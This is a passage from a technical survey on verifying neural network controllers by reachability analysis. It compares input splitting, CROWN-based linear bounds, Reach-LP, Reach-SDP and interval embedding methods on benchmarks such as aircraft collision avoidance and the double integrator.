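If the analysis splits only the initial set, the number of cells needed for a given precision grows exponentially with the horizon. Reducing the half-width at step ten to 0.01 would take about 6,400 cells. Splitting again at each step avoids this growth, but the merging can bring back the wrapping effect when there are several state variables.

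Akinwande and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on two benchmarks, a unicycle and a satellite-style attitude controller. With a limit of 96 subproblems, allowing cuts at later steps gave final sets 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller in volume than cutting only the initial set. Their tool already keeps state and action together within each step, so the improvement comes from reducing other errors and gives little indication of how much the separate analysis would improve.

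The number of state variables is the harder limit. Cutting each of $n$ coordinates into $N$ parts makes $N^n$ cells. With ten parts per coordinate, a two-variable system has 100 cells, the six-variable cruise control problem has a million, and a twelve-variable quadrotor has $10^{12}$. Halving the excess in every direction multiplies the number of cells by $2^n$, which is 4 for two variables and 4,096 for twelve.

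Adaptive splitting reduces computation by dividing the input region only where needed. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025) tests whether trajectories draw closer together everywhere in a box, and splits the box into $2^n$ smaller ones only if the test fails. The interval bounds still become exact only as the boxes shrink to points.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) instead splits a cell along the dimension that most separates the controller's actions in the two halves, estimating that separation from a few simulations. This fits the earlier result that the one-step gap cannot exceed the spread of the controller term. If the action hardly varies within a cell, the separate analysis loses little precision there, however wide the cell is, so splitting it further helps little.

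### Where splitting has worked

Splitting the input region into cells works most clearly for controllers with few inputs and a short list of possible actions. If the network chooses the same action everywhere in a cell, the output range is a single point. The separate analysis then pairs every state in the cell with the action the network actually chooses, so it loses nothing there.

In Julian and Kochenderfer's mountain car proof, almost every cell allows only one of the car's three actions. A verifier found 344,127 possible actions in total across the 341,523 cells, so at most 2,604 cells, under 1%, could have had more than one. The remaining error came mainly from the grid, since the method adds a whole cell to the reachable set if any part of it might be reached. A cell that appears in its own computed next set can never drop out, so they kept dividing such cells until none were left.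 They then proved that the car reaches the goal from every starting state under disturbances of up to 0.25, whereas worst-case simulations succeeded almost up to 0.5. Julian and Kochenderfer attribute part of this difference to over-approximation.

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) applied the method to two larger problems, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, which are simplified versions of real collision avoidance software. VerticalCAS tells a pilot to climb or descend, choosing from nine advisories, and HorizontalCAS chooses from five turning advisories. Each network has only three inputs because a separate network handles each previous advisory.

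For VerticalCAS, finding the possible advisories in every cell took 5.54 hours of processor time for 653,600 cells. The analysis proved that the aircraft are at least 390 feet apart vertically when they lose horizontal separation, and 100 feet is enough to avoid a near collision. For HorizontalCAS, the analysis used 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time, and it proved a separation of 1,046 feet, where 500 feet is required. Both analyses run until the reachable set stops changing, so the proofs cover all later times. The proofs hold only if the aircraft accelerate and turn within the assumed limits.

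Tighter ranges alone do not solve the problem, but the verifier's speed still matters. An earlier analysis of VerticalCAS by Julian and Kochenderfer used Reluplex and took 175 processor-hours to answer 32.8 million queries. The later analysis used ReluVal, which answered 52.5 million queries in 5.54 hours on slightly larger networks.

The HorizontalCAS proof failed when the two aircraft flew at equal speed, because the excess let the intruder come closer than it really could. The method also failed when it allowed for position errors of up to 5%. Julian and Kochenderfer had to enlarge the cells when computing the advisories, and many cells then produced both a strong left and a strong right turn. The analysis could not rule out a controller that alternated between the two until the aircraft met. Some of that ambiguity is real, since a sensor error can produce either advisory at the same true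 position.

### When the separate analysis is good enough

Even a loose computed set is enough to prove safety if it does not intersect the unsafe region. The separate analysis is most likely to produce such a set when the horizon is short, the feedback is weak, or the plant is strongly stable on its own.

How short the horizon must be depends on how quickly the feedback acts, not on the number of control steps. Take a continuous plant $\dot{x} = \alpha x + \beta u$ with $u = -kx$, $\beta k > 0$ and very short control steps. The true half-width after time $T$ is $r e^{(\alpha - \beta k)T}$, and the separate analysis gives $r e^{(\alpha + \beta k)T}$, which is too large by a factor of

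$$e^{2\beta k T}.$$

The response time of the feedback is $1/(\beta k)$. The computed set is 22% too wide after a tenth of a response time, which is often tolerable, but it is 7.4 times as wide as it should be after one response time and about 400 times after three. More frequent control steps do not help, because each step adds less excess but there are more steps. Weak feedback has a long response time, so the analysis can cover a longer horizon before the set becomes too wide.

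For a plant that settles by itself, the separate analysis may work over an unlimited horizon. Suppose a disturbance of size up to $d$ enters the one-variable discrete plant at every step, and the feedback opposes the plant. The true half-width levels off at $d/(1 - |a - bk|)$, and the computed one at $d/(1 - |a| - |bk|)$ if $|a| + |bk| < 1$. With $a = 0.5$ and $bk = 0.1$, these are $1.67d$ and $2.5d$, and many safety margins could cover the difference. Raising $bk$ to $0.3$ changes them to $1.25d$ and $5d$. At $bk = 0.5$, the computed set grows without limit, although the true half-width is only $d$.

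Having few state variables makes splitting the input region practical when the other conditions fail. The aircraft proofs run over long horizons with plants that do not settle by themselves. They succeed because three inputs and a short list of advisories make it possible to use cells in which little or none of the link between state and action is lost.

Wang and colleagues also warn that range methods may accumulate large errors if the plant is nonlinear or the initial set is large.

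Work from 2025 and 2026 keeps parts of the approach, chiefly because network verifiers already exist and handle large networks. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) deals with controllers that act on camera images. It starts from an existing verifier for networks in isolation and splits the initial set into uniform cells. It also simulates samples from each cell to look for failures, and adds adaptive refinement and symbolic and backward analysis for the cells still unresolved.

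For discrete-time plants, there is now less reason to use a verifier only for output ranges. Li and colleagues show that alpha-beta-CROWN can take the whole closed-loop map $f(x, \pi(x))$ as input and bound the next state directly.

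## How do linear bounds on the controller keep the link between state and action?

A verifier such as alpha-beta-CROWN can bound the next state directly because it encloses the network between two linear functions of the input, rather than passing plain intervals through it, and takes a maximum or minimum only at the end. For a controller, these functions are affine bounds on the action in terms of the state, so they contain the relation that the separate analysis discards. Substituting them into the plant's equation before maximising keeps most of that relation.

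### Two lines around each neuron

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced the underlying method, CROWN, to prove that no small change to an image could alter a neural network's classification of it. CROWN replaces each activation function with two lines, one above and one below, over the range of inputs the neuron can receive.

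Suppose the input $z$ of a ReLU neuron lies between $z^-$ and $z^+$. If the whole range is positive, the neuron passes its input on unchanged, and both lines are simply $z$. If the whole range is negative, the output is zero and so are both lines. A gap appears only if the range contains both signs, in which case the neuron is "unstable". The upper line then joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through the origin:

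$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{z^+}{z^+ - z^-}\,(z - z^-), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

*Beta-CROWN* (2021) states the bounds in this form. Any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, and the choice of slope matters a great deal in a closed loop.

Sigmoid and tanh bend upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. The upper line is a tangent if the input range is entirely positive, and the chord between the curve's two ends if it is entirely negative. If the range contains both signs, the upper line passes through the left end of the curve and is tangent to it further right, or is the chord if the range ends before the point of tangency.

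### From neurons to the whole network

CROWN combines the lines by working backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. To get an upper bound, it replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each neuron that has a negative weight with its lower line. This gives a linear function of the inputs to that layer. Those inputs are weighted sums of the layer before, so the replacement can continue until only the network's own input is left. The lower bound uses the opposite choices. For a controller the result is

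$$\underline{K}x + \underline{d} \;\le\; \pi(x) \;\le\; \overline{K}x + \overline{d} \qquad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

The lines depend on each neuron's input range, so CROWN first runs the same procedure on every earlier layer, treating each one as the output layer. The running time grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of their width. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues could bound the outputs of a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

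A network with two hidden neurons shows how the signs work:

$$\pi(x) = -k\,\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\big].$$

This equals $-kx$, the linear controller from earlier sections. For $x$ in $[-1, 1]$ both neurons are unstable, and with the same lower slope $\alpha$ for each, the substitution gives

$$-k\big(\alpha + \tfrac12\big)x - \tfrac{k}{2} \;\le\; \pi(x) \;\le\; -k\big(\alpha + \tfrac12\big)x + \tfrac{k}{2}.$$

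The controller is exactly linear, yet the two bounds are $k$ apart, because CROWN encloses each ReLU without regard to the other.

### One pair of bounds, two uses

The largest value of the upper bound and the smallest value of the lower bound over $X$ form a fixed output range, for which Zhang and colleagues derive a formula. This range is enough for a classifier, but in a closed loop it discards the slopes $\underline{K}$ and $\overline{K}$, which describe how the action depends on the state.

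The alternative is to put the affine bounds into the plant's equation first. Take the plant $x_{t+1} = ax_t + bu_t$ with $|x_t| \le r$, and suppose that the two bounds share a slope $\kappa$, so that the action is $\kappa x_t$ plus or minus at most $g$. The half-width of the next set is then

$$|a + b\kappa|\,r + |b|\,g \quad \text{with substitution}, \qquad \big(|a| + |b\kappa|\big)\,r + |b|\,g \quad \text{with a range}.$$

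Substitution lets terms from the plant and the controller cancel before the calculation takes absolute values. The opponent from the earlier section can no longer choose from the whole output range. At each state, it has to choose an action that lies between the two lines.

### Reach-LP

Everett and colleagues turned this into Reach-LP, a method for linear plants, $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + c$. It describes the next set by its faces, each with an outward direction $l$, and finds how far the set can extend in each direction.

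1. Run CROWN on the controller over the current set $X_t$ to get the affine bounds.
2. Choose a direction $l$. Action number $j$ affects the extent $l \cdot x_{t+1}$ through the $j$-th entry of $l^\top B$. If that entry is positive or zero, take the upper bound on the action, and otherwise the lower bound. Collect the chosen slopes in a matrix $K_l$ and the constants in a vector $d_l$.
3. Substitute the chosen bounds for the action:
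$$l \cdot x_{t+1} \;\le\; l^\top (A + BK_l)\,x_t + l^\top (Bd_l + c).$$
4. Maximise the right-hand side over all $x_t$ in $X_t$.

Choosing $l$ to point both ways along each axis gives a box. Using more directions gives a polytope that fits more closely, but the running time grows in proportion to the number of directions.

The link survives in the third line, where the state appears only once and the coefficients of plant and controller have already been added. If $X_t$ is a polytope, the last step is a linear program, the standard problem of maximising a linear function under linear constraints. For a box with centre $\hat{x}$ and half-widths $\varepsilon_i$, there is a closed formula. Writing $m$ for the row $l^\top(A + BK_l)$, the maximum of $m \cdot x_t$ is

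$$m \cdot \hat{x} + \sum_i \varepsilon_i\,|m_i|,$$

because each coordinate goes to whichever end of its interval makes the total larger. For a ball in another norm, the sum becomes the dual norm of the vector with entries $\varepsilon_i m_i$. (The dual of the $p$-norm is the $q$-norm with $1/p + 1/q = 1$, so a box, with $p = \infty$, gives $q = 1$ and the sum above.) In tests by Everett and colleagues, the formula took 0.017 seconds where a linear program solver took 0.229, and both gave the same sets.

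The running example, $x_{t+1} = x_t - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t)$ on $[-1, 1]$, needs only two directions. The ReLU lies between $\alpha x$ and $(x+1)/2$. The controller's minus sign swaps the two lines, so

$$-\tfrac12(x + 1) \;\le\; u \;\le\; -\alpha x.$$

For the largest next state, we substitute the upper bound on the action and get $x - \alpha x = (1 - \alpha)x$, whose maximum is $1 - \alpha$. For the smallest, we substitute the lower bound and get $x - (x+1)/2 = (x - 1)/2$, whose minimum is $-1$. The computed set is therefore

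$$[-1,\; 1 - \alpha].$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the computed set is $[-1, 0]$, which is exact. It stays exact because the neuron's input is never positive after the first step, so the gap disappears. With $\alpha = 0$, the computed set is $[-1, 1]$, and it remains $[-1, 1]$ at every later step if the slope stays the same. This is twice the true width, but unlike the set from the separate analysis, it does not grow.

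In the drawing with state and action as axes, the affine bounds enclose the controller's graph in a triangle with half the area of the rectangle from the separate analysis. With $\alpha = 0$, one corner of the triangle is state 1 with action 0, which leaves the state at 1. With $\alpha = 1$, state −1 with action 1 replaces that corner. The controller never produces an action of 1, so this pair lies outside even the rectangle. However, it adds no state outside the true set, because it moves the state from −1 to 0.

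### Choosing the slope

A slope that gives a tight output range for the controller can be a bad choice for the closed loop. In the running example, collapsing the bounds gives the range $[-1, \alpha]$, which is exact for $\alpha = 0$ and twice as wide as the exact range for $\alpha = 1$. For the next state, however, $\alpha = 1$ gives the tighter range. Minimizing the area between the two lines does not help choose a slope here, since the area is the same for every $\alpha$.

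No single slope $\alpha$ works best for every loop, as the two-neuron controller shows. With the plant $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$ and initial states in $[-1, 1]$, the affine bounds give an interval for the next state with half-width $|1 - k(\alpha + \tfrac12)| + \tfrac{k}{2}$.

| Gain $k$ | True half-width | Exact output range | Affine, $\alpha = 0$ | Affine, $\alpha = 1$ | Affine, best $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
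| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 ($\alpha = 1$) |
| 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 ($\alpha = 1/2$) |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.75 ($\alpha = 1/6$) |

For a gain of 1.5, the wrong slope forfeits most of the advantage over the separate analysis.

Slope optimisation searches for good slopes automatically. *Fast and Complete* (2020) used a gradient-based procedure to tighten bounds of this kind, and the version that adjusts the lower slopes of the ReLUs became known as alpha-CROWN. The search can stop at any time and the bounds will still be sound, because every lower slope between 0 and 1 is valid. The search should optimise the bound on the next state. A verifier does this if it is given the whole closed-loop map, but if it is given only the controller, it tends to choose slopes that tighten the controller's output range.

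Even the best slope leaves an excess of 0.5 for a gain of 1, but splitting the box can remove it. According to Li and colleagues, alpha-beta-CROWN splits a box whenever the bound is inconclusive and processes tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. Splitting works better with linear bounds than in the separate analysis. If no neuron changes sign within a cell, the controller is linear there, the two bounds coincide, and the only remaining excess comes from the shape of the set. Splitting the running example at zero makes the affine result exact whatever the slope. The separate analysis still gives $[-1, 1]$ with the same two cells, because it pairs state 1 with action 0 in the right-hand cell.

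### Quadratic constraints instead of lines

Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Reach-SDP*, had already kept the link in a different way. They describe each ReLU output $y = \max(0, z)$ by three conditions that together determine it completely:

$$y \ge z, \qquad y \ge 0, \qquad y^2 = zy.$$

They add a condition for each pair of neurons, which expresses that their outputs never differ by more than their inputs do. The state, the output of every neuron and the action then become entries of one long vector. The conditions on the state set, on the network and on a candidate for the next set each become a quadratic expression in this vector, with matrices $M_{\text{in}}$, $M_{\text{mid}}$ and $M_{\text{out}}$. The candidate is valid if

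$$M_{\text{in}} + M_{\text{mid}} + M_{\text{out}} \preceq 0,$$

meaning that the sum has no positive eigenvalue. In any real step, the first two expressions are zero or positive. The third must therefore be zero or negative, and this is exactly the condition for the next state to lie in the candidate set. A solver looks for the smallest candidate that passes, by adjusting how much weight each condition gets. Problems of this type are called semidefinite programs.

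In the running example, this approach gives the exact set without anyone choosing a slope. The condition $y \ge x$ immediately gives $x_{t+1} = x - y \le 0$. For the other end, the identity

$$2(x_{t+1} + 1) = (1 - x^2) + (x_{t+1} + 1)^2 + y^2$$

holds whenever $y^2 = xy$. Every term on the right is zero or positive for $x$ in $[-1, 1]$, so $x_{t+1} \ge -1$.

The drawback is the size of the matrices, which have a row for every neuron. Hu and colleagues demonstrated the method on the moving mass from earlier, known in the literature as the double integrator, controlled by a network with 15 hidden neurons. They proved that the system reaches a small square around the origin in six steps from every state in the initial box. They also verified one second of flight for a quadrotor with six state variables and a controller with 64 hidden neurons, using ellipsoids for the computed sets.

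### The comparison on the double integrator

Everett and colleagues compared the methods on the same moving mass, using a controller with two hidden layers of five neurons each. They trained it to imitate a conventional controller that plans ten steps ahead. The error in the next table is the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around simulated states, minus 1. The last column converts this into an average factor per side.

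| Method | Link between state and action | Time | Error | Factor per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN output range | lost | 0.023 s | 654,556 | 809 |
| Simulation-guided output range | lost | 0.888 s | 70,218 | 265 |
| Reach-LP | kept | 0.017 s | 1,590 | 40 |
| Reach-SDP | kept | 42.57 s | 207 | 14 |
| Reach-LP, 16 cells | kept | 0.263 s | 34 | 5.9 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 cells | kept | 670.26 s | 12 | 3.6 |

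The comparison between the first row and Reach-LP is the most informative, because both use CROWN on the same network. The method in the first row collapses CROWN's bounds into a range, while Reach-LP substitutes them into the dynamics. Substitution reduces the error about 400-fold in area, or 20-fold per side, and takes no longer.

Without splitting, Reach-LP is nearly eight times looser than Reach-SDP, but about 2,500 times faster by the listed times. Everett and colleagues use some of the time saved to split the initial set into 16 cells. Their main claim, a fivefold reduction in conservatism in 150 times less computation, is based on comparing Reach-LP with splitting to Reach-SDP without it. If both methods use 16 cells, Reach-SDP is again tighter, by a factor of about three in area.

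The figures are best read as orders of magnitude. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021), the first publication of the method, reported errors of 848 for Reach-LP and 206 for Reach-SDP on what appears to be the same problem. With 16 cells, the errors were almost equal, at 19.87 and 19.35. The main result was a tenfold reduction in error in half the time, and the time saving was no larger because the method still relied on a linear program solver. Reach-LP without splitting was also the only one of the four variants that could not prove that the mass reaches its goal while avoiding the unsafe region, so keeping the link does not guarantee a proof.

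The difference in speed grows with network depth. With ten hidden layers of five neurons, Reach-SDP took more than 800 seconds and Reach-LP took less than 0.75 seconds.

Everett and colleagues also tested the method on two larger systems. For a quadrotor with six state variables and 64 hidden neurons, Reach-LP computed 12 reachable sets, covering 1.2 seconds of flight, in 0.11 seconds. For a model of part of the International Space Station with 270 state variables and three actions, the analysis took about 25 seconds. They plotted only two of the 270 variables and gave no error figure, so the second test is evidence of speed but provides little evidence of tightness.

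### Noise, action limits and polynomial plants

A real controller receives a measurement $y = Cx + \nu$, where $\nu$ is a bounded sensor error. Reach-LP computes the affine bounds over all possible measurements, and the matrix in the substitution becomes $A + BK_lC$. The error adds a term $BK_l\nu$, which the method sets to its worst value for each face, as it does with disturbances to the plant. A steep controller amplifies sensor noise in the computed set, as it would in reality. The quadrotor test included both sensor noise and plant disturbances. Everett and colleagues point out that Reach-SDP is not guaranteed to cover the worst case under noise.

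Limits on the action are harder to handle. Clipping the action to a minimum and a maximum is equivalent to adding two ReLU layers to the network, an idea that Everett and colleagues took from Hu and colleagues. The lower lines of these extra ReLUs must have slope zero, because otherwise the bounds could exceed the limits. As a result, if the network's raw output may exceed the maximum somewhere in the state set, the upper bound on the action becomes the maximum itself, which does not depend on the state. If the raw output may cross both limits, both bounds are constant and the link between state and action is lost completely. Splitting the state set into smaller cells helps, because the raw output then stays within the limits throughout most of them.

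If the plant has polynomial terms, the substitution works as before, but the last step must maximise a polynomial over the state set, which is hard in general. Everett and colleagues introduce a new variable for each product of state variables and solve a semidefinite program that bounds the maximum from above. They tested this on six steps of a Duffing oscillator, a spring whose force includes a cubic term. The computed sets were noticeably looser than those for linear plants. Nonlinear plants in continuous time need other techniques.

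The affine bounds can also be used backwards in time. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz et al., 2022) starts from an obstacle and finds the states that could lead to it. Passing a set backwards through a network is difficult because a ReLU output of zero could come from any negative input. The method avoids this by first ignoring the network and computing a box of states from which some permitted action would hit the obstacle. It then runs CROWN forwards over that box. A state remains in the set if an action between CROWN's two bounds for that state leads to the obstacle, and the system is safe if no initial state remains. Working backwards helps when trajectories can pass an obstacle on either side, because a single convex forward set containing both routes would also contain the obstacle.

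### Work from 2025 and 2026

Much recent work concerns how to get from one step to the next. Reach-LP summarises each computed set as a box or polytope and starts the next step from that shape, which brings back the wrapping effect. The alternative is to chain several copies of the closed loop and bound the final state as a function of the initial one. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes the choice as a trade-off between computation and tightness. For the moving mass with a linear controller, chaining would remove the wrapping effect completely.

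*Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) and *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) make the same distinction for nonlinear plants, calling the step-by-step version "concrete" and the chained version "symbolic". Both enclose the plant's nonlinear functions between piecewise linear surfaces and encode these surfaces and the controller in a mixed-integer linear program. Such a program can represent the bends exactly, but *Polyhedral Enclosures* names scalability as the main obstacle to the symbolic version.

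Akinwande and colleagues address that obstacle by returning to linear bounds. They replace each piecewise linear surface with a single linear function over a box, so that CROWN-style propagation can pass through plant and controller alike. Suppose the lower surface has height $L(p)$ at each point $p$ of a grid. For any slope vector $a$, the function

$$a \cdot x + \min_p \big( L(p) - a \cdot p \big)$$

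stays below the surface everywhere in the box. The slope is therefore free, like $\alpha$ for a ReLU, and the same gradient methods can tune it. The resulting bounds run through all the steps at once and preserve the relation between earlier and later states. Where they are too loose, the algorithm can split either a neuron or the plant's state.

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) extends the approach to controllers with memory. It can represent each unstable ReLU exactly, but the computation grows with the number of unstable ReLUs. To limit this growth, it relaxes some of them by enclosing each in a triangle bounded by the upper line and the two branches of the ReLU. It uses the triangle's area to choose which ones to relax, because relaxing all of them would make the sets too conservative.

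*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) gives up some freedom in the slopes by requiring the upper and lower bounds to share one. The network's output then becomes one linear function of the state plus an interval. This is a Taylor model of degree one, which the plant analysis can use without conversion. The restriction loosens the result moderately in the running example, where a shared slope means $\alpha = 1/2$ and the computed set is $[-1, 0.5]$, halfway between the results for slopes of 0 and 1.

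## How can interval methods for nonlinear plants account for feedback?

Reach-LP keeps the link between state and action by adding the controller's slopes to the plant's coefficients before it maximises. A nonlinear plant has partial derivatives instead of fixed coefficients. They measure how strongly its motion responds to each state variable and to the action. These derivatives change little over a small box, so bounds on them can replace the coefficients. Jafarpour and colleagues developed this idea for continuous-time plants (journal version 2024) and built it into ReachMM, a Python tool that computes every set as a box.

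### Inclusion functions

An inclusion function for a function $g$ takes a box and returns an interval that contains every value of $g$ on that box:

$$\underline{G}(\underline{x}, \overline{x}) \;\le\; g(z) \;\le\; \overline{G}(\underline{x}, \overline{x}) \qquad \text{for every } z \in [\underline{x}, \overline{x}].$$

The minimal inclusion function returns the smallest such interval. Computing it means finding the true maximum and minimum of $g$ over the box, which is usually too hard.

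A natural inclusion function takes much less computation. It applies interval arithmetic to the formula for $g$, so it suffers from the dependency problem. *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) gives the example of $(x+1)^2$ on $[-1, 1]$, which yields the exact range $[0, 4]$ in this form but $[-1, 4]$ when expanded to $x^2 + 2x + 1$.

A Jacobian-based inclusion function uses bounds on the derivatives instead. (The Jacobian is the matrix of all partial derivatives.) If the derivative of a one-variable function lies between $\underline{J}$ and $\overline{J}$ on the interval, then

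$$g(\underline{x}) + \underline{J}\,(z - \underline{x}) \;\le\; g(z) \;\le\; g(\underline{x}) + \overline{J}\,(z - \underline{x}).$$

Interval analysts usually expand around the midpoint of the box. Jafarpour and colleagues expand around a corner. If $\underline{x}$ is the lower corner, $z - \underline{x}$ is never negative for any state $z$ in the box, so the larger derivative always gives the upper bound. Both bounds are then linear in the state, which lets the controller's slopes be added later. The method can also combine several corners. For $x^3$ on $[-1, 1]$, expanding around the two ends gives $[-1, 5]$ and $[-5, 1]$, which overlap in the exact range, $[-1, 1]$.

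### One trajectory for a whole box

A box in $n$ dimensions has $n$ lower and $n$ upper bounds. An embedding system treats these $2n$ numbers as the state of a larger system and gives each of them a differential equation. With an inclusion function $F$ for the closed loop $f(x, \pi(x))$, the equations are

$$\dot{\underline{x}}_i = \underline{F}_i \text{ on the face } x_i = \underline{x}_i, \qquad \dot{\overline{x}}_i = \overline{F}_i \text{ on the face } x_i = \overline{x}_i.$$

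A trajectory can leave the box only through a face. On the upper face for coordinate $i$, every state has $x_i = \overline{x}_i$. The face moves outwards at least as fast as the fastest of these states, so none can overtake it. A single trajectory of the embedding system therefore encloses all trajectories of the original system.

The computation is one ordinary simulation with twice as many variables, plus a call to the network verifier at each integration step. The guarantee applies to the exact solution of the embedding equations. ReachMM approximates that solution with Euler steps, so a strict proof also requires a bound on the integration error. Harapanahalli and colleagues noted in 2023 that the interval library ReachMM uses did not yet account for rounding errors.

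### Inserting the network's interval

What remains is to find an inclusion function for the closed loop. The interconnection-based construction takes an inclusion function $F^{\mathrm{o}}$ for the plant, with the action as a separate input, and inserts the verifier's interval for the action:

$$\underline{F}^{\mathrm{con}}(\underline{x}, \overline{x}) = \underline{F}^{\mathrm{o}}\big(\underline{x}, \overline{x},\, \underline{N}(\underline{x}, \overline{x}),\, \overline{N}(\underline{x}, \overline{x})\big),$$

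and likewise for the upper bound. Here $\underline{N}$ and $\overline{N}$ are the smallest and largest values of the affine bounds on the network.

This resembles the separate analysis, except that the embedding system evaluates the formula on one face at a time. Each face fixes one coordinate, so the action interval covers only the actions for states with that value. With a single state variable, each face is a single point. If the network bounds are exact there, the analysis loses no precision, and the factor $e^{2\beta kT}$ from the one-variable plant in continuous time disappears. This does not work in discrete time, because a state can jump over a face without landing on it.

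With more variables, the construction keeps the controller's response only to the fixed coordinate. For a linear plant with one action, $\dot{x} = Ax + Bu$ and $u = Kx$, and a box centred on the origin with half-widths $r_j$, let $a_{ij}$ be the entries of $A$ and $m_{ij}$ those of $BK$. If the bounds on the controller are exact, the half-widths change at the following rates.

| Treatment of the controller | Rate of change of $r_i$ |
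|---|---|
| Separate output range | $a_{ii} r_i + \lvert m_{ii}\rvert r_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (\lvert a_{ij}\rvert + \lvert m_{ij}\rvert)\, r_j$ |
| Interconnection-based | $(a_{ii} + m_{ii})\, r_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (\lvert a_{ij}\rvert + \lvert m_{ij}\rvert)\, r_j$ |
| Interaction-based | $(a_{ii} + m_{ii})\, r_i + \sum_{j \ne i} \lvert a_{ij} + m_{ij}\rvert\, r_j$ |

In the earlier two-variable example with $u = -3x_1 - 3x_2$, the separate analysis found no box that holds the state. The interconnection-based construction finds one for every ratio $\xi_1/\xi_2$ between 1/2 and 5/4. That range is still narrower than the range with the controller switched off, so even this construction makes a helpful controller look harmful for some boxes.

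The 2023 conference paper by Jafarpour and colleagues compares three ways to compute the action interval. The "global" version uses the whole box, the "hybrid" version runs CROWN once on the whole box and evaluates the resulting lines on each face, and the "local" version runs CROWN again for each face. Hybrid is never looser than global, because it maximises the same lines over a smaller set. In a test on a vehicle model, hybrid produced much smaller sets than global in about the same time. Local was much slower than hybrid and produced sets of about the same size. The paper states that local is never looser than hybrid for ReLU networks, but the proof assumes that CROWN's lines tighten whenever the box shrinks, which may not hold if the verifier chooses a new lower slope for each box.

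### Letting first-order effects cancel

The interaction-based construction puts the affine bounds themselves into the plant's equation. It expands the plant around a corner $(\underline{x}, \underline{u})$, where $\underline{u}$ is the lower end of the action interval. Let $\overline{J}_x$ and $\overline{J}_u$ be upper bounds on the plant's derivatives with respect to the state and the action. For every state $z$ in the box,

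$$f(z, \pi(z)) \;\le\; f(\underline{x}, \underline{u}) + \overline{J}_x (z - \underline{x}) + \overline{J}_u (\pi(z) - \underline{u}).$$

The construction then replaces $\pi(z)$ with its upper affine bound $\overline{K}z + \overline{d}$ where the entry of $\overline{J}_u$ is positive, and with the lower bound $\underline{K}z + \underline{d}$ where it is negative. If $[\cdot]^+$ and $[\cdot]^-$ stand for the positive and negative entries of a matrix, with zeros elsewhere, the coefficients of $z$ add up to

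$$\overline{H} = \overline{J}_x + [\overline{J}_u]^+\,\overline{K} + [\overline{J}_u]^-\,\underline{K}.$$

The constant terms are

$$f(\underline{x}, \underline{u}) - \overline{J}_x\,\underline{x} - \overline{J}_u\,\underline{u} + [\overline{J}_u]^+\,\overline{d} + [\overline{J}_u]^-\,\underline{d}.$$

The method maximises over the box only at this point, one coordinate at a time as in Reach-LP. The lower bound has the same form with the roles reversed.

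The matrix $\overline{H}$ plays the same role as $A + BK_l$ does in Reach-LP, so opposing effects of the plant and controller cancel inside it. Jafarpour and colleagues show that, for a linear plant, the construction is the same as Reach-LP's formula for boxes.

A plant with two state variables shows the difference:

$$\dot{x}_1 = -x_1 + x_2 + u, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = 0, \qquad u = -x_2, \qquad x_2 \in [-1, 1].$$

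The controller cancels $x_2$ exactly, so $\dot{x}_1 = -x_1$ and every true $x_1$ tends to 0. Inserting $u \in [-1, 1]$ separately gives an upper bound that follows $\dot{\overline{x}}_1 = -\overline{x}_1 + 1 + 1$ and tends to 2, and a lower bound that tends to −2. The interconnection-based construction gives the same box, $[-2, 2]$, because fixing $x_1$ on a face of the box still lets $x_2$ vary. The interaction-based construction first adds the coefficients of $x_2$, which sum to $1 - 1 = 0$, so both bounds on $x_1$ tend to 0.

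Jafarpour and colleagues prove that both constructions are sound for nonlinear plants, although the proof for the interaction-based one assumes that the plant is continuously differentiable. For linear plants, they also prove that the interaction-based box lies inside the interconnection-based one at all times. Their claim that the interaction-based construction "fully captures" first-order interaction describes the form of the bounds. For nonlinear plants, this construction does not always give the smaller box.

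### How fast the excess shrinks

Adding a square to the example makes the plant nonlinear:

$$\dot{x}_1 = -x_1 + x_2 + x_2^2 + u, \qquad u = -x_2, \qquad x_2 \in [-r, r].$$

Each true $x_1$ now tends to $x_2^2$, which lies between 0 and $r^2$. Inserting the action interval gives a box that tends to $[-2r,\; 2r + r^2]$. In the interaction-based construction, the plant's derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $1 + 2x_2$, which lies in $[1 - 2r,\; 1 + 2r]$. The controller's slope of −1 cancels the 1 in this derivative, and the box tends to $[-3r^2,\; 5r^2]$.

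| $r$ | True range | Interconnection-based | Interaction-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 1] | [−2, 3] | [−3, 5] |
| 0.1 | [0, 0.01] | [−0.2, 0.21] | [−0.03, 0.05] |
| 0.01 | [0, 0.0001] | [−0.02, 0.0201] | [−0.0003, 0.0005] |

The excess width is $4r$ for the interconnection-based construction and $7r^2$ for the interaction-based one. Making the box ten times narrower reduces the first tenfold and the second a hundredfold. But when $r$ is above 4/7, the interaction-based box is wider, because the derivative then varies too much for its bounds to be useful.

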